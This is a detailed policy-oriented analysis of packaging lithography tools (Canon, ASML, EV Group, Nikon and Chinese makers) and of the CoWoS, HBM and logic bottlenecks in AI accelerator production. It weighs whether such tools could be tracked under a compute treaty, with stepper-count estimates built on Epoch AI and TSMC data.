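The Canon lens could print finer lines than its stated resolution of 0.8 micrometres if the resist and the flatness of the wafer allowed it. That resolution, with an NA of 0.24, implies a k1 of about 0.53, while ASML's packaging scanner relies on 0.38. At a k1 of 0.38, the Canon lens would print lines of about 0.58 micrometres. If a treaty sorted tools by advertised resolution, a tool's classification would therefore depend partly on how cautiously its maker advertises.

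Canon has long had competitors. In *ASML's XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*, Raaijmakers (2025) counted about ten suppliers positioning themselves in packaging lithography and said that two American companies, Onto Innovation and Veeco, had done good business in this market for years. Kulicke & Soffa, better known for machines that attach wires to chips, sells a lithography tool that reaches 1.2 micrometres, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Advanced Packaging Lithography System Market Research Report 2026* (2026).

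### ASML's packaging scanner

ASML came to this market late. It announced in October 2025 that it had shipped its first product for advanced packaging, the XT:260 scanner (ASML, 2025).

The machine has two platforms for carrying wafers, called stages, so it can expose one wafer while measuring the position of the next. ASML says it processes 270 wafers an hour at a dose of 340 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. Thick resist generally needs a high dose, so a stepper takes longer to expose each field.

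ASML says its tool is up to four times as productive as existing tools, which it does not name. Tom's Hardware thinks the most likely comparison is Canon's FPA-5520iV. Buyers cannot check the claim against Canon's public figures, because Canon measured its speed gains at a dose of 1,000 millijoules per square centimetre, about three times the dose ASML used.

The scanner's advantage in accuracy is clearer. Tom's Hardware gives the XT:260's overlay, the error in placing one layer on top of another, as 35 nanometres, compared with 100 to 150 for Canon's tool. Tight overlay matters most for hybrid bonding. The scanner also accepts wafers up to 1.7 millimetres thick, more than twice the usual thickness, and can align to TSVs through the silicon. Both abilities suit wafers already bonded to something else.

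The wide field, at 52 by 66 millimetres, is less of an advantage because it is slightly smaller than the one Canon has offered since 2021.

ASML has published little about demand. It did not disclose who received the first machine, according to Techzine's *First ASML scanner for advanced packaging delivered*. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's third-quarter 2025 results call, mentions strong interest from several customers but does not give the number of orders. Li's *ASML reframes its China strategy with advanced packaging debut of TWINSCAN XT:260* connects the launch to ASML's business in China, where the company expected sales to fall sharply in 2026.

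ASML also offers the XT:260 for making image sensors, displays and photonics (devices that handle light), so a registry entry for the machine would not by itself identify an accelerator packaging line.

### Mask aligners and maskless tools

A mask aligner is simpler and has no projection lens. It holds a full-size mask just above the wafer and shines light through it, exposing the whole wafer at once. The light spreads after passing the edges of the pattern, so the finest printable feature is roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap between mask and resist. With i-line light, which has a wavelength of 0.365 micrometres, and a gap of 20 micrometres, that is √(0.365 × 20), or about 2.7 micrometres.

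A mask aligner that holds the mask slightly above the resist prints too coarsely for the 2-micrometre wires in CoWoS-R, but finely enough for C4 bumps or the copper posts in CoWoS-L. Pressing the mask against the resist gives finer lines but can damage both. SUSS MicroTec, a German company, has long specialised in mask aligners. A registry that covered only steppers and scanners would leave out mask aligners, although they can print several of the layers in an accelerator package.

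Maskless tools, also called digital or direct-writing tools, use computer-controlled exposure heads to write the design onto the resist with laser light, without a mask. The Austrian toolmaker EV Group introduced the Lithoscale XT, a maskless tool with up to six heads working in parallel (EV Group, 2025). It prints lines just under 2 micrometres wide across a whole 300-millimetre wafer, or a square panel of the same width, without stitching separate exposure fields together.

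The main attraction of maskless tools is that they can change the pattern from one die to the next. If moulding has pushed a die out of place, the software shifts the wires to meet it, whereas a stepper or mask aligner can only print what is on the mask. Maskless tools have been too slow for mass production. EV Group says the new model is up to five times as fast as its predecessor and fast enough for mass production, but its announcement doesn't give the speed in wafers per hour.

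A plant that writes patterns directly doesn't have to order masks, so inspectors can't use a mask maker's records to check what the plant produced. But EV Group's machine can write a unique identifier on each die as it works. If a treaty required these identifiers, they could help inspectors trace finished packages.

Nikon is entering this part of the market too. Its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports the first order for the DSP-100, its digital tool for packaging, and says the company expects to gain market share in the later years of its current business plan.

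### Panel tools

Nikon designed the DSP-100 for substrates larger than conventional packaging equipment can handle. Packaging companies want larger substrates because big rectangular packages leave much of a round wafer unused. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres, the size Ushio used in its large-field demonstration, has about 3.7 times the area of a 300-millimetre wafer, and rectangles can fill nearly all of it.

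Panel tools can be projection machines, like Ushio's, or maskless ones, like Nikon's. Canon also plans an i-line machine for large panels. Panel tools matter more for future accelerators than for current ones, since TSMC builds its CoWoS interposers on wafers, but they would widen the range of machines a registry has to cover. A definition of packaging lithography based on 300-millimetre wafers would exclude them.

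### Front-end machines in packaging plants

Packaging plants also use lithography tools designed for making chips. The most common are i-line steppers from ASML's PAS 5500 family, which dates from the 1990s. Engineers at companies such as TSMC and Intel already know the older front-end machines, which helps them reach good yields quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, however, the machines are too expensive for most packaging steps and limit output. TSMC's plants for CoWoS and its chip-stacking processes contain so much front-end equipment that they usually cost more than $3 billion each, as much as a chip fab did in the early 2010s.

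A company with both a fab and a packaging plant can reassign a machine from chips to interposers without buying, selling or exporting anything. The change would not appear in sales records, and the machine would look the same. Inspectors could detect it only by checking what the machine was printing or the plant's production records.

The table compares the packaging tools with published specifications. EV Group's announcement gives neither an aperture nor an overlay figure.

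| Tool | Type | Finest lines | Numerical aperture | Area per exposure | Overlay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon FPA-5520iV | i-line stepper | 1.5 µm | 0.15–0.18 | 52 × 34 mm | 150 nm |
| Canon, HR option | i-line stepper | 0.8 µm | 0.15–0.24 | 52 × 34 mm | 150 nm |
| Canon, LF option | i-line stepper | 1.5 µm, or 1.0 µm with an upgrade | 0.15–0.24 | 52 × 68 mm | 150 nm |
| Canon, LF2 option | i-line stepper | 0.8 µm | 0.12–0.24 | 52 × 68 mm | 100 nm |
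| ASML Twinscan XT:260 | i-line scanner | 0.4 µm | 0.25–0.35 | 52 × 66 mm | 35 nm |
| EV Group Lithoscale XT | Maskless laser tool | Just under 2 µm | – | Whole wafer | – |

### How many makers, and how many machines

Estimates of the number of makers depend on what they include. Raaijmakers counts ten companies pursuing the packaging market. GII Korea's *Global Lithography Equipment Market to Reach US$845.3 Million by 2030* lists 47 competitors, but it also covers tools for LEDs and MEMS, which are tiny mechanical devices such as motion sensors.

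Canon may dominate the part of the market that matters most for AI. The Japanese business magazine FACTA reports in *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026) that Canon has a monopoly position in equipment that AI chips require, and that a Canon product held up TSMC's expansion in 2024. If so, a treaty body could learn a lot about new packaging lines from Canon alone, at least for now. But dominating sales would not make Canon the only company able to make such equipment. ASML's scanner has finer resolution and better overlay, and TSMC was printing interposers on older ASML machines before Canon had a wide-field stepper to sell.

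Canon doesn't publish separate sales figures for packaging tools. Its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports 48 semiconductor lithography machines sold between April and June, mainly for AI packaging and memory. Thirty-one were i-line machines and 17 used KrF lasers, which produce light of 248 nanometres. Canon plans to sell 227 machines in all of 2026, including 157 i-line ones. Some of the 157 will go to fabs that make older kinds of chip, so fewer than 157 will be for packaging. Canon completed a new plant in Utsunomiya, north of Tokyo, in July 2025, and describes the need for more factory capacity as urgent.

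Nikon sells far fewer. Its *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026) shows 18 machines in the "i-line, etc." category for the year to March 2025 and a forecast of 21 for the next, including refurbished machines. So together the two Japanese companies sell at most about 180 i-line machines a year, for all purposes. ASML sells more machines than that each year, counting all types, so a treaty body could easily record the Japanese sales.

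The machines already in use are a much bigger problem, because no maker publishes how many of its machines are in use. If, for illustration, Canon had shipped an average of 100 i-line machines a year from 2001 to 2025, the total would be 2,500, more than seven times the 340 EUV machines on ASML's list. Many of them would now be in fabs, universities and sensor factories with no connection to AI.

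Market research estimates vary too much to be of much use in checking a country's declarations. MarketPublishers valued 2025 sales of packaging lithography systems at $265 million, with the top five companies holding over 75 per cent, while Market Research Forecast projected $448 million for the same market and year, about 70 per cent more. Unit counts are also estimates. According to *Scanner & Stepper shipments remain flat in 2025* (2025), TechInsights' analysts combine financial reports with information from suppliers and their own analysis. They sort machines by light source, which puts an i-line stepper for bumps in the same category as one for power chips. A treaty body would need the makers' own sales records, with the customer and purpose of each machine.

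### Chinese suppliers

China has its own supplier of packaging steppers, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). Market Research Forecast lists it among the major companies in packaging lithography, and MarketPublishers' *Global Lithography Equipment for Advanced Packaging Market Growth 2025-2031* profiles only SMEE, SUSS, Veeco and EV Group. Neither source gives SMEE's sales or the performance of its machines.

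SMEE also competes with ASML and Nikon in deep-ultraviolet tools for the front end, according to a news report reposted by SemiWiki. Those tools are harder to build than a packaging stepper because they use shorter wavelengths and need much tighter overlay. A company that can build them should have little trouble making an i-line lens of modest aperture.

A second Chinese company has entered the field. DIGITIMES's *Chinese equipment maker wins first large-format PLP lithography order for AI packaging* (2026) reports that Circuit Fabology Microelectronics Equipment (CFMEE) won China's first commercial order for a lithography tool that handles large packaging panels. The order, reported in July 2026, brought the company into the market for AI packaging equipment. It shows that a customer is willing to pay for a Chinese machine in one of the newest parts of the market, but not that the tool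 works well in mass production.

Foreign governments therefore could not count on stopping Chinese packaging by withholding lithography tools, though they might slow it or make it less accurate. A complete registry would also need China to declare what its own toolmakers sell at home. Without those declarations, foreign makers' records would cover China's imports but miss the domestic machines that a secret packaging line would be most likely to use.

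### Comparison with EUV machines

EUV machines are the benchmark for a traceable tool, and packaging tools differ from them most obviously in having more makers. ASML's records cover every EUV machine in the world. A comparable list of packaging tools would need records from about ten companies in Japan, the Netherlands, the United States, Austria, Germany and China, and if one company's records were missing, the others could not fill the gap.

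Packaging tools are also far smaller than the bus-sized EUV scanners. Canon's stepper has a main body 2.3 metres wide, 3.3 metres deep and 2.7 metres high, which takes up less floor than a parking space. The stepper still needs a cleanroom and a good deal of supporting equipment, but an inspector could not expect to spot one from outside a building.

The price difference is larger still. A standard EUV machine can cost $300 million, according to SemiWiki. The newest type, which has a higher numerical aperture, can cost up to $400 million, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. By the lower estimate, the entire packaging lithography market in 2025 was worth $265 million, less than the price of one standard EUV machine.

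Makers do not publish prices for packaging tools, but the market estimates allow a rough upper limit. If half of the 157 i-line machines Canon plans for 2026 are for packaging, and Canon took the whole $448 million of the higher estimate, each would cost less than $6 million. The one-half share is a guess and the market estimate is weak, so the result is useful only as an order of magnitude. At a few million dollars each, packaging tools are affordable to many more buyers than EUV machines are, and buying one is much less conspicuous.

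The gap in yearly sales is narrower. ASML has capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans to increase that by 30 per cent for 2027, to about 85 (ASML, 2026). Canon's i-line sales are only about twice that.

Owners of EUV machines depend on ASML's engineers, who would notice if an owner stopped ordering parts or a machine disappeared from its building. I-line tools last for decades. Canon aims to have its i-line and KrF machines, counting all those shipped since 2001, available for work at least 95 per cent of the time in 2030, when the oldest of them will be nearly thirty years old. Canon therefore still supports old machines, and its service records could help a treaty body find them. It is less clear how long an owner could manage without Canon. An owner with spare lamps and parts could probably keep a stepper going for some time, because a mercury lamp is far simpler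 than the light source in an EUV machine, which makes tin plasma with a laser.

The makers of i-line machines are also less able to monitor them remotely than ASML is with its connected EUV fleet. Canon lists a remote console and standard factory-communication software as options for the FPA-5520iV, so a customer can buy the machine without either. A treaty could require such connections on new machines, but retrofitting older ones would require finding them first.

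Older lithography tools change hands regularly, some through ASML itself, but EUV machines have no comparable second-hand market. Evertiq's *XIVER adds ASML DUV lithography to its Eindhoven foundry* (2026) describes how XIVER, a small Dutch chipmaker, acquired a PAS 5500 to make finer structures for photonic and other devices. The announcement came in October 2026, and XIVER expects the machine to be running in 2027. A delay like this would give inspectors some time to notice a transfer, if the seller had already declared the machine.

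## Whether packaging and memory have limited accelerator output

Shortages of packaging and of high-bandwidth memory have both held back accelerator production since 2024, though not always at the same time, and advanced logic also ran short in 2026. The third premise in the case for registering packaging tools is therefore truer of some periods than others. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much of each component the leading accelerator designers use.

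### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

No company publishes how many accelerators it makes each quarter or how much packaging they take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates these figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The group starts with revenue, which companies report for whole divisions, and calculates the number of chips sold from estimated prices and an assumed mix of products. It then adds chips that a company made but did not sell. Nvidia, for example, wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 accelerators after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Dividing that amount by the cost of each chip's components gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, all of which had used memory and packaging.

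The next step turns chips into components. For packaging, the formula is:

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

The yield is the fraction of packages that work. If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95 per cent of them work, 100,000 accelerators need about 6,600 wafers. The formula for logic also allows for dies that fail their own test. Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars by multiplying the memory in each chip by a price per gigabyte.

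Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes a chip's logic about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, with the memory already on hand. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each comes to 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, using its own method, estimated 385,000. Epoch AI estimates HBM supply by combining the memory makers' revenue with their market shares. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them.

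Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each one a range, picks a random value from every range, calculates the shares and repeats the process many times. It reports the median and an interval containing 90 per cent of the results. The first published version draws each value independently, so its interval will be too narrow if several inputs are wrong in the same direction, which could easily happen when they come from the same few analysts.

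### Why the packaging figures differ

That first version found that the four designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. Epoch AI inferred that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the CoWoS share at 80–85 per cent once capacity had grown. Using its detailed method, it estimates that the designers used 87 per cent of CoWoS capacity, about 90 per cent of HBM and about 10 per cent of logic over the whole of 2025.

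The packaging figures cover different periods. The designers used 99 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, then 83, 86 and 84 per cent in the next three. The May figure covers those last three quarters, and the higher first quarter raises the full-year average to 87 per cent.

Because of the eight-week lag, the older figure of over 90 per cent compares demand with supply from about November 2024 to late 2025. That window contains 580,000 to 625,000 wafers and leaves out the final weeks of 2025, when capacity was highest. The same year-end estimates give about 645,000 wafers for the calendar year. 87 per cent of that is about 560,000 wafers, which is 93 per cent of the middle of the older range. The change of window is therefore enough to explain the gap between 87 per cent and the older figure. Epoch AI also changed how it counts inventory, so the match may be partly luck.

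### Heavy use and scarcity

AI chip designers' high share of HBM purchases does not prove that HBM is in short supply. HBM has few uses outside AI, so they would buy most of it even if memory makers had idle production lines.

The HBM estimate cannot detect idle production lines, because Epoch AI divides the designers' use by the value of HBM sold. The four designers took 97 per cent of that value in the last quarter of 2025, so almost nobody else was buying, but the share would be the same even if the memory makers could have produced a third more.

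The CoWoS estimate is better evidence because Epoch AI divides by capacity, so idle lines would lower the share. A share of 99 per cent does suggest a shortage if the capacity estimate is right, but Epoch AI calls that quarter's estimate fragile. In many of its random draws, the designers used more packaging than existed, which is impossible, so at least some of the inputs must be wrong.

In the model, about 85,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity in 2025 did not go to the four designers. This remainder is also hard to interpret, because some of it may have been idle, some went to other customers, and some is error. JP Morgan's estimate for Broadcom, which helps Google produce its accelerators, is 15,000 wafers higher than Epoch AI's estimate for Google, and the difference could include chips for Meta.

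An input can be scarce even if accelerators use only a small share of it. TSMC's most advanced fabs were busy in 2025, mostly with chips for other products, and Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four accelerator designers combined.

What matters is which input runs out first. For a single design, the relation is:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic ÷ logic per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging ÷ packaging per chip)

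Suppose the industry has enough logic for 110 accelerators, enough memory for 105 and enough packaging for 100. Expanding packaging by 20 per cent would add only five accelerators, because memory would become the limit. Usage shares alone cannot show which input limits output. Better signs would be suppliers turning customers away, buyers paying more, or finished parts piling up in front of the scarce step.

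### Packaging first, then memory

The evidence for a packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 is fairly strong. In October 2024, TechPowerUp reported that TSMC said it would double CoWoS capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI notes that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026. These statements are consistent with the model's figures of 98 and 99 per cent for the two tightest quarters.

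The shortage affected some kinds of CoWoS more than others. CoWoS-L, which TSMC introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell, had low yields until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024. By mid-2025, stocks of the older CoWoS-S were building up while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. A plant can evidently have spare capacity for one kind of interposer and too little for another, and it can increase output by improving yields, without buying more machines.

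The four designers' share of the HBM market rose from 64–68 per cent in 2024 to 85 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, and continued to rise. One reason is that newer accelerators carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100. The other reason is that US export controls largely removed Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, which raised the American designers' share but also left more memory for them. HBM sales fell from about $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, yet the four designers' purchases grew from about $4.8 billion to $5.6 billion. The first jump in their share is therefore weak evidence that memory was getting harder for them to obtain.

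The evidence for the second half of 2025 is better. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, and by May 2026 major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. Such an offer is stronger evidence than a supplier's statement that it is sold out, because it costs the buyer money. It also suggests that the shortage was at least partly in the fabs that print memory dies, and a front-end registry would list those fabs' scanners.

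Nvidia's inventory is consistent with a memory shortage. A large stock of unused HBM would have meant that something else was limiting its output. The company had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and under Epoch AI's assumptions about $1.4 billion of that was HBM for accelerators. At the rate Nvidia was using HBM in late 2025, this would last about two weeks. The calculation assumes that HBM made up half of the relevant materials, which is a guess because Nvidia doesn't publish a breakdown.

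### Several shortages at once in 2026

Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as accelerators moved to 3-nanometre processes. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process and its successor, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre one.

TSMC's results calls show the supply of logic chips tightening during the year. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei recounted a cloud company's remark that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". The remark answered a question about electricity, so it compares chips with power, not wafers with packaging. In April, an analyst on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) said customers were calling wafers their biggest constraint. Wei did not disagree, and replied that supply would stay very tight, that a new fab takes two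 to three years to build, and that TSMC was adding three for 3-nanometre chips.

Packaging was still a problem, however. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's competing EMIB-T technology because customers could use it to package more of the wafers they buy from TSMC. This is the closest thing to public evidence of logic dies waiting for packaging. Companies seldom welcome a competitor, and the remark makes sense only if limited packaging was keeping some customers from ordering more wafers.

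On the same call Wei described the gap between demand and supply for TSMC's most advanced chips as very big. He also said that testing machines were in short supply, and that the tools delaying production were sometimes in the front end and sometimes in the back end. All of this can be true at once because one customer may have enough 3-nanometre wafers but too little packaging, while another has the reverse.

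The real shortage may be much smaller than the gap between orders and supply. Wei told analysts that customers' forecasts add up to more than the real demand, even when each customer is sincere, and that TSMC has to use its own judgement.

Shortages continued into the autumn. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity and its CoWoS packaging were all in short supply. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's third-quarter results call, reported that the company decided in October to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production to begin in the first half of 2028. TSMC was also converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work.

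Prices don't show which shortage was worst, because packaging and chip production were apparently both becoming more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, published on 27 October, relayed a TrendForce report that TSMC might charge up to 20 per cent more for CoWoS, which TSMC had not confirmed. TrendForce had also reported price rises for TSMC's chip production in July.

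TSMC's prices are a poor gauge of scarcity. Wei said the company would not suddenly raise them four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. When capacity is short, TSMC mostly rations it among customers. Memory makers appear to have been less restrained in raising prices. Wei joked that he envied one memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, compared with TSMC's 68, though that figure covers the whole company, including its sales of ordinary memory.

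Epoch AI considered logic a softer constraint because accelerator designers could outbid other customers for wafers. This can be tested against TSMC's revenue, which groups accelerators with server processors and networking chips as "high-performance computing". Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, revenue from this group grew from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion (from 55 to 68 per cent of the total), while smartphone revenue fell only from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion (from 32 to 21 per cent). Most of the growth must have come from extra output and higher prices, with relatively little from wafers that phone makers gave up. Outbidding phone makers may be harder than Epoch AI assumed, or accelerator designers may not yet have tried very hard.

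### TSMC's packaging capacity

All figures for CoWoS capacity are estimates or reported plans, and those for 2026 onwards vary considerably. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026 comes from earlier analyst reports. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report from September, gives a higher figure. For 2027, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites "market chatter" and adds that toolmakers need at least seven to nine months to deliver.

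| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Earlier forecasts used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Later estimate in AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk reported by Chen |
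| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported plan in AsiaAI.FYI |

TSMC's packaging capacity has grown about ninefold in three years, if the later estimate for 2026 is right, but packaging still limited some customers. TSMC paid for this growth with a modest part of its budget. Packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together receive 10 to 20 per cent of the $60–64 billion it plans to invest in 2026.

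The number of accelerators will grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting larger. TSMC already mass-produces packages the size of five reticles and is developing versions the size of nine and fourteen, according to 张. If every package grew from five reticles to nine while capacity doubled from 130,000 wafers to 260,000, package output would rise by only about a tenth. Total computing power would rise by more, because each package would contain much more silicon.

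TSMC's figures also omit the growing amount of packaging done by other companies. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that ASE, Amkor and UMC are expanding similar packaging. One reason is that Nvidia's bookings leave less than half of TSMC's capacity for other customers. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, attributes much of ASE's growth to TSMC's continuing shortfall. A treaty body would have to watch more companies the longer the shortage lasts.

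### What a moving bottleneck means for a treaty list

A treaty drafted around the current bottleneck would have put CoWoS first in early 2025 and HBM first a year later. By the middle of 2026, there would have been good reason to add 3-nanometre fabs. A list meant to last ten years would outlive several such changes, so today's shortage is a poor basis for choosing what to list.

Inspectors can count packages whether or not a packaging plant is running at full capacity. A shortage matters more for a treaty that limits production, because a limit takes effect sooner at a stage with no spare capacity.

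Epoch AI's estimates of capacity shares are more useful for judging the effect of a capacity freeze than for finding bottlenecks. If a treaty had frozen capacity at the end of 2025, the four designers, which were using about 84 per cent of CoWoS capacity, could have increased their output by only about 19 per cent by taking over the rest. Taking over the remaining HBM capacity would have allowed growth of about 3 per cent. But they were using only about a tenth of advanced logic capacity, so a freeze on logic fabs alone would in principle have let them expand tenfold by taking wafers from phones and PCs. In practice, memory and packaging would have limited their growth much earlier, unless those industries had been free to keep growing.

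Few products other than accelerators need advanced packaging or HBM, so a limit on either would affect accelerators almost immediately and do little harm to the rest of the electronics industry. This is a better argument for including them in a treaty than the claim that they are bottlenecks.

A treaty that froze new capacity but counted only newly built packaging plants would miss the conversion of existing factories. Memory makers can switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, since an HBM wafer needs only a few more steps. Chipmakers might also convert older fabs to packaging. When an analyst asked in January about reports that TSMC was doing this, Wei confirmed that the company was cutting production on smaller wafers to use its resources more flexibly, but did not say that packaging would replace it.

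## Whether lithography is what limits packaging

Lithography probably isn't what limits TSMC's packaging capacity, at least for now, although the fourth premise in the case for registering packaging tools requires it to be. A few dozen ordinary steppers could print TSMC's whole CoWoS output, and Canon alone plans to sell more i-line machines than that in 2026. When TSMC's chief executive calls CoWoS tight, he means that the company can't finish as many packages as its customers want, and the cause could be too few bonders, substrates or finished buildings.

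### How many steppers CoWoS needs

TSMC doesn't publish the number of steppers in its packaging plants, but a short formula gives an estimate:

tools needed = wafers per month × passes per wafer ÷ (wafers per hour × productive hours per month)

A pass is one trip of a wafer through the tool to print one layer, however many fields that takes. Suppose TSMC packages 130,000 wafers a month, AsiaAI.FYI's figure for the end of 2026, and each wafer needs ten passes. TSMC would then need 1.3 million passes a month. ASML rates its packaging scanner at 270 wafers an hour, so a machine that works 80 per cent of a 30-day month, or 576 hours, could handle 155,520 passes. TSMC would need about 8 of them. ASML says the scanner is up to four times as productive as existing tools. If TSMC used machines that ran at a quarter of the scanner's speed, it would need about 33.

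Ten passes is an assumption, and a rough count of the process steps puts it near the bottom of the range. A CoWoS-S interposer with two to five metal layers takes nine to fifteen passes: one for the TSVs, four to ten for the wiring and four for the two sets of bumps. Any capacitors add more. An eight-layer CoWoS-R interposer takes about 20. CoWoS-L takes about nine, not counting the bridges, which come from separate wafers that each supply many interposers.

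The speed is also uncertain because it depends on the dose. Canon's speed figures are based on a dose about three times ASML's. If every layer needed that dose and the time per wafer rose in proportion, the slower tool would process only about 23 wafers an hour. That is too pessimistic, since only thick resists need so much light and a tool spends part of its time moving wafers, but it gives an upper limit on the time per wafer.

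| Passes per wafer | Wafers per hour | Tools needed for 130,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 270 | 8 |
| 20 | 270 | 17 |
| 10 | 67.5 | 33 |
| 20 | 67.5 | 67 |
| 20 | 23 | About 200 |

The number of wafers could be lower. Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 a month for the end of 2026, which would reduce every result by 15 to 31 per cent.

The estimate also omits several things that would raise the number of tools needed. Stitching takes extra time, and a plant has to strip and reprint any layer that fails inspection. No two lenses distort an image in exactly the same way, so engineers may keep a wafer on one machine, or on a matched group, for layers that must line up closely. Some machines then stand idle while others have a queue. TSMC also needs tools for research, and a spare stepper in Taiwan can't serve a line in Arizona. If all this doubled the number of slower tools, which is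 a guess, TSMC would need about 67 to 134.

TSMC already owns the tools for its existing lines, so the number of steppers it would need to add matters more than the total. Going from 130,000 wafers a month to the 200,000 rumoured for 2027 would take 18 to 36 more of the slower steppers, before allowing for the omissions. Even 36 is less than a quarter of the 157 i-line machines in Canon's plan for 2026, though not all of those are for packaging.

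TSMC also has a strong reason to buy more steppers than it needs. One slower stepper can handle 1,900 to 3,900 CoWoS wafers a month. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000, so a missing stepper could hold up at least $23 million of packaging a month, while the machine probably costs less than $6 million. Equipment vendors cited by TrendForce also say that CoWoS needs less capital per unit of capacity than processes that depend on EUV. Steppers could stay scarce for long only if their makers were physically unable to build enough of them.

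### Steppers per million accelerators

The number of tools needed to make a given number of accelerators is a more useful figure for a treaty. If 16 packages fit on a wafer, a million accelerators a year need 62,500 wafers, or about 5,200 a month. At ten lithography passes per wafer, that is about 52,000 passes a month, and a slower stepper can do about 39,000. One or two steppers would therefore be enough for the interposers.

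Sixteen packages per wafer is reasonable for current sizes. Epoch AI calculates the number for each accelerator from the size of its interposer but doesn't publish the results in its methodology. About 20 interposers of TSMC's 43-by-58-millimetre test size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer if they are laid in rows and 3 millimetres are lost at the edge. The wafer holds 12 square interposers with the area of five reticles, or about five with the area of nine. With 12 per wafer, 20 passes and a packaging yield of 95 per cent, a million accelerators would need just under four slower steppers. With nine-reticle interposers, they would need about nine steppers.

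Actual production figures give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, more than half of the world's supply. Eight to sixteen slower steppers could have printed all 377,000.

HBM needs a separate calculation because its wafers are different. An accelerator with eight twelve-high stacks contains 96 memory dies. Epoch AI takes 11 by 11 millimetres as the standard footprint of a stack, and about 500 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Assuming 80 per cent of them survive testing and stacking, making a million accelerators a year takes 240,000 memory wafers, or 20,000 a month. Each wafer needs one pass for the TSVs and up to four for the bumps on its two sides. At five passes per wafer, that is 100,000 passes a month, enough work for two or three slower steppers. If the pillars and bumps needed only one pass per side, the work would occupy about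 one and a half steppers. Sixteen-high stacks with the full five passes would need three and a half.

At current package sizes, about three to seven slower steppers could do all the coarse lithography for a million accelerators a year. The base dies would require less than one additional stepper.

Needing few tools doesn't prove that they are easy to get. The same 20,000 memory wafers might need four EUV layers each. ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives the current speed of its EUV machines as 230 wafers an hour, so these layers would need only about 0.6 of a machine, yet EUV machines are scarce. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that even the increase planned for 2027, followed by another 30 per cent in 2028, would not meet demand. Packaging steppers are easier to get because more companies make them and they are simpler to build.

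### What has held up new packaging lines

Chen reported in July 2026 that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months from order to delivery. In late October, Tom's Hardware put the wait at eight months. A packaging line can't open until its last essential tool arrives, but neither figure is broken down by type of machine, so they don't show which tool is in shortest supply.

Many packaging toolmakers seem to have had capacity left to sell. Chen reports that they were waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders, and that the delay had raised fears of price-cutting as well as late deliveries. Suppliers with more orders than they could fill would have little reason to cut prices. TSMC's own delay therefore accounted for part of the wait.

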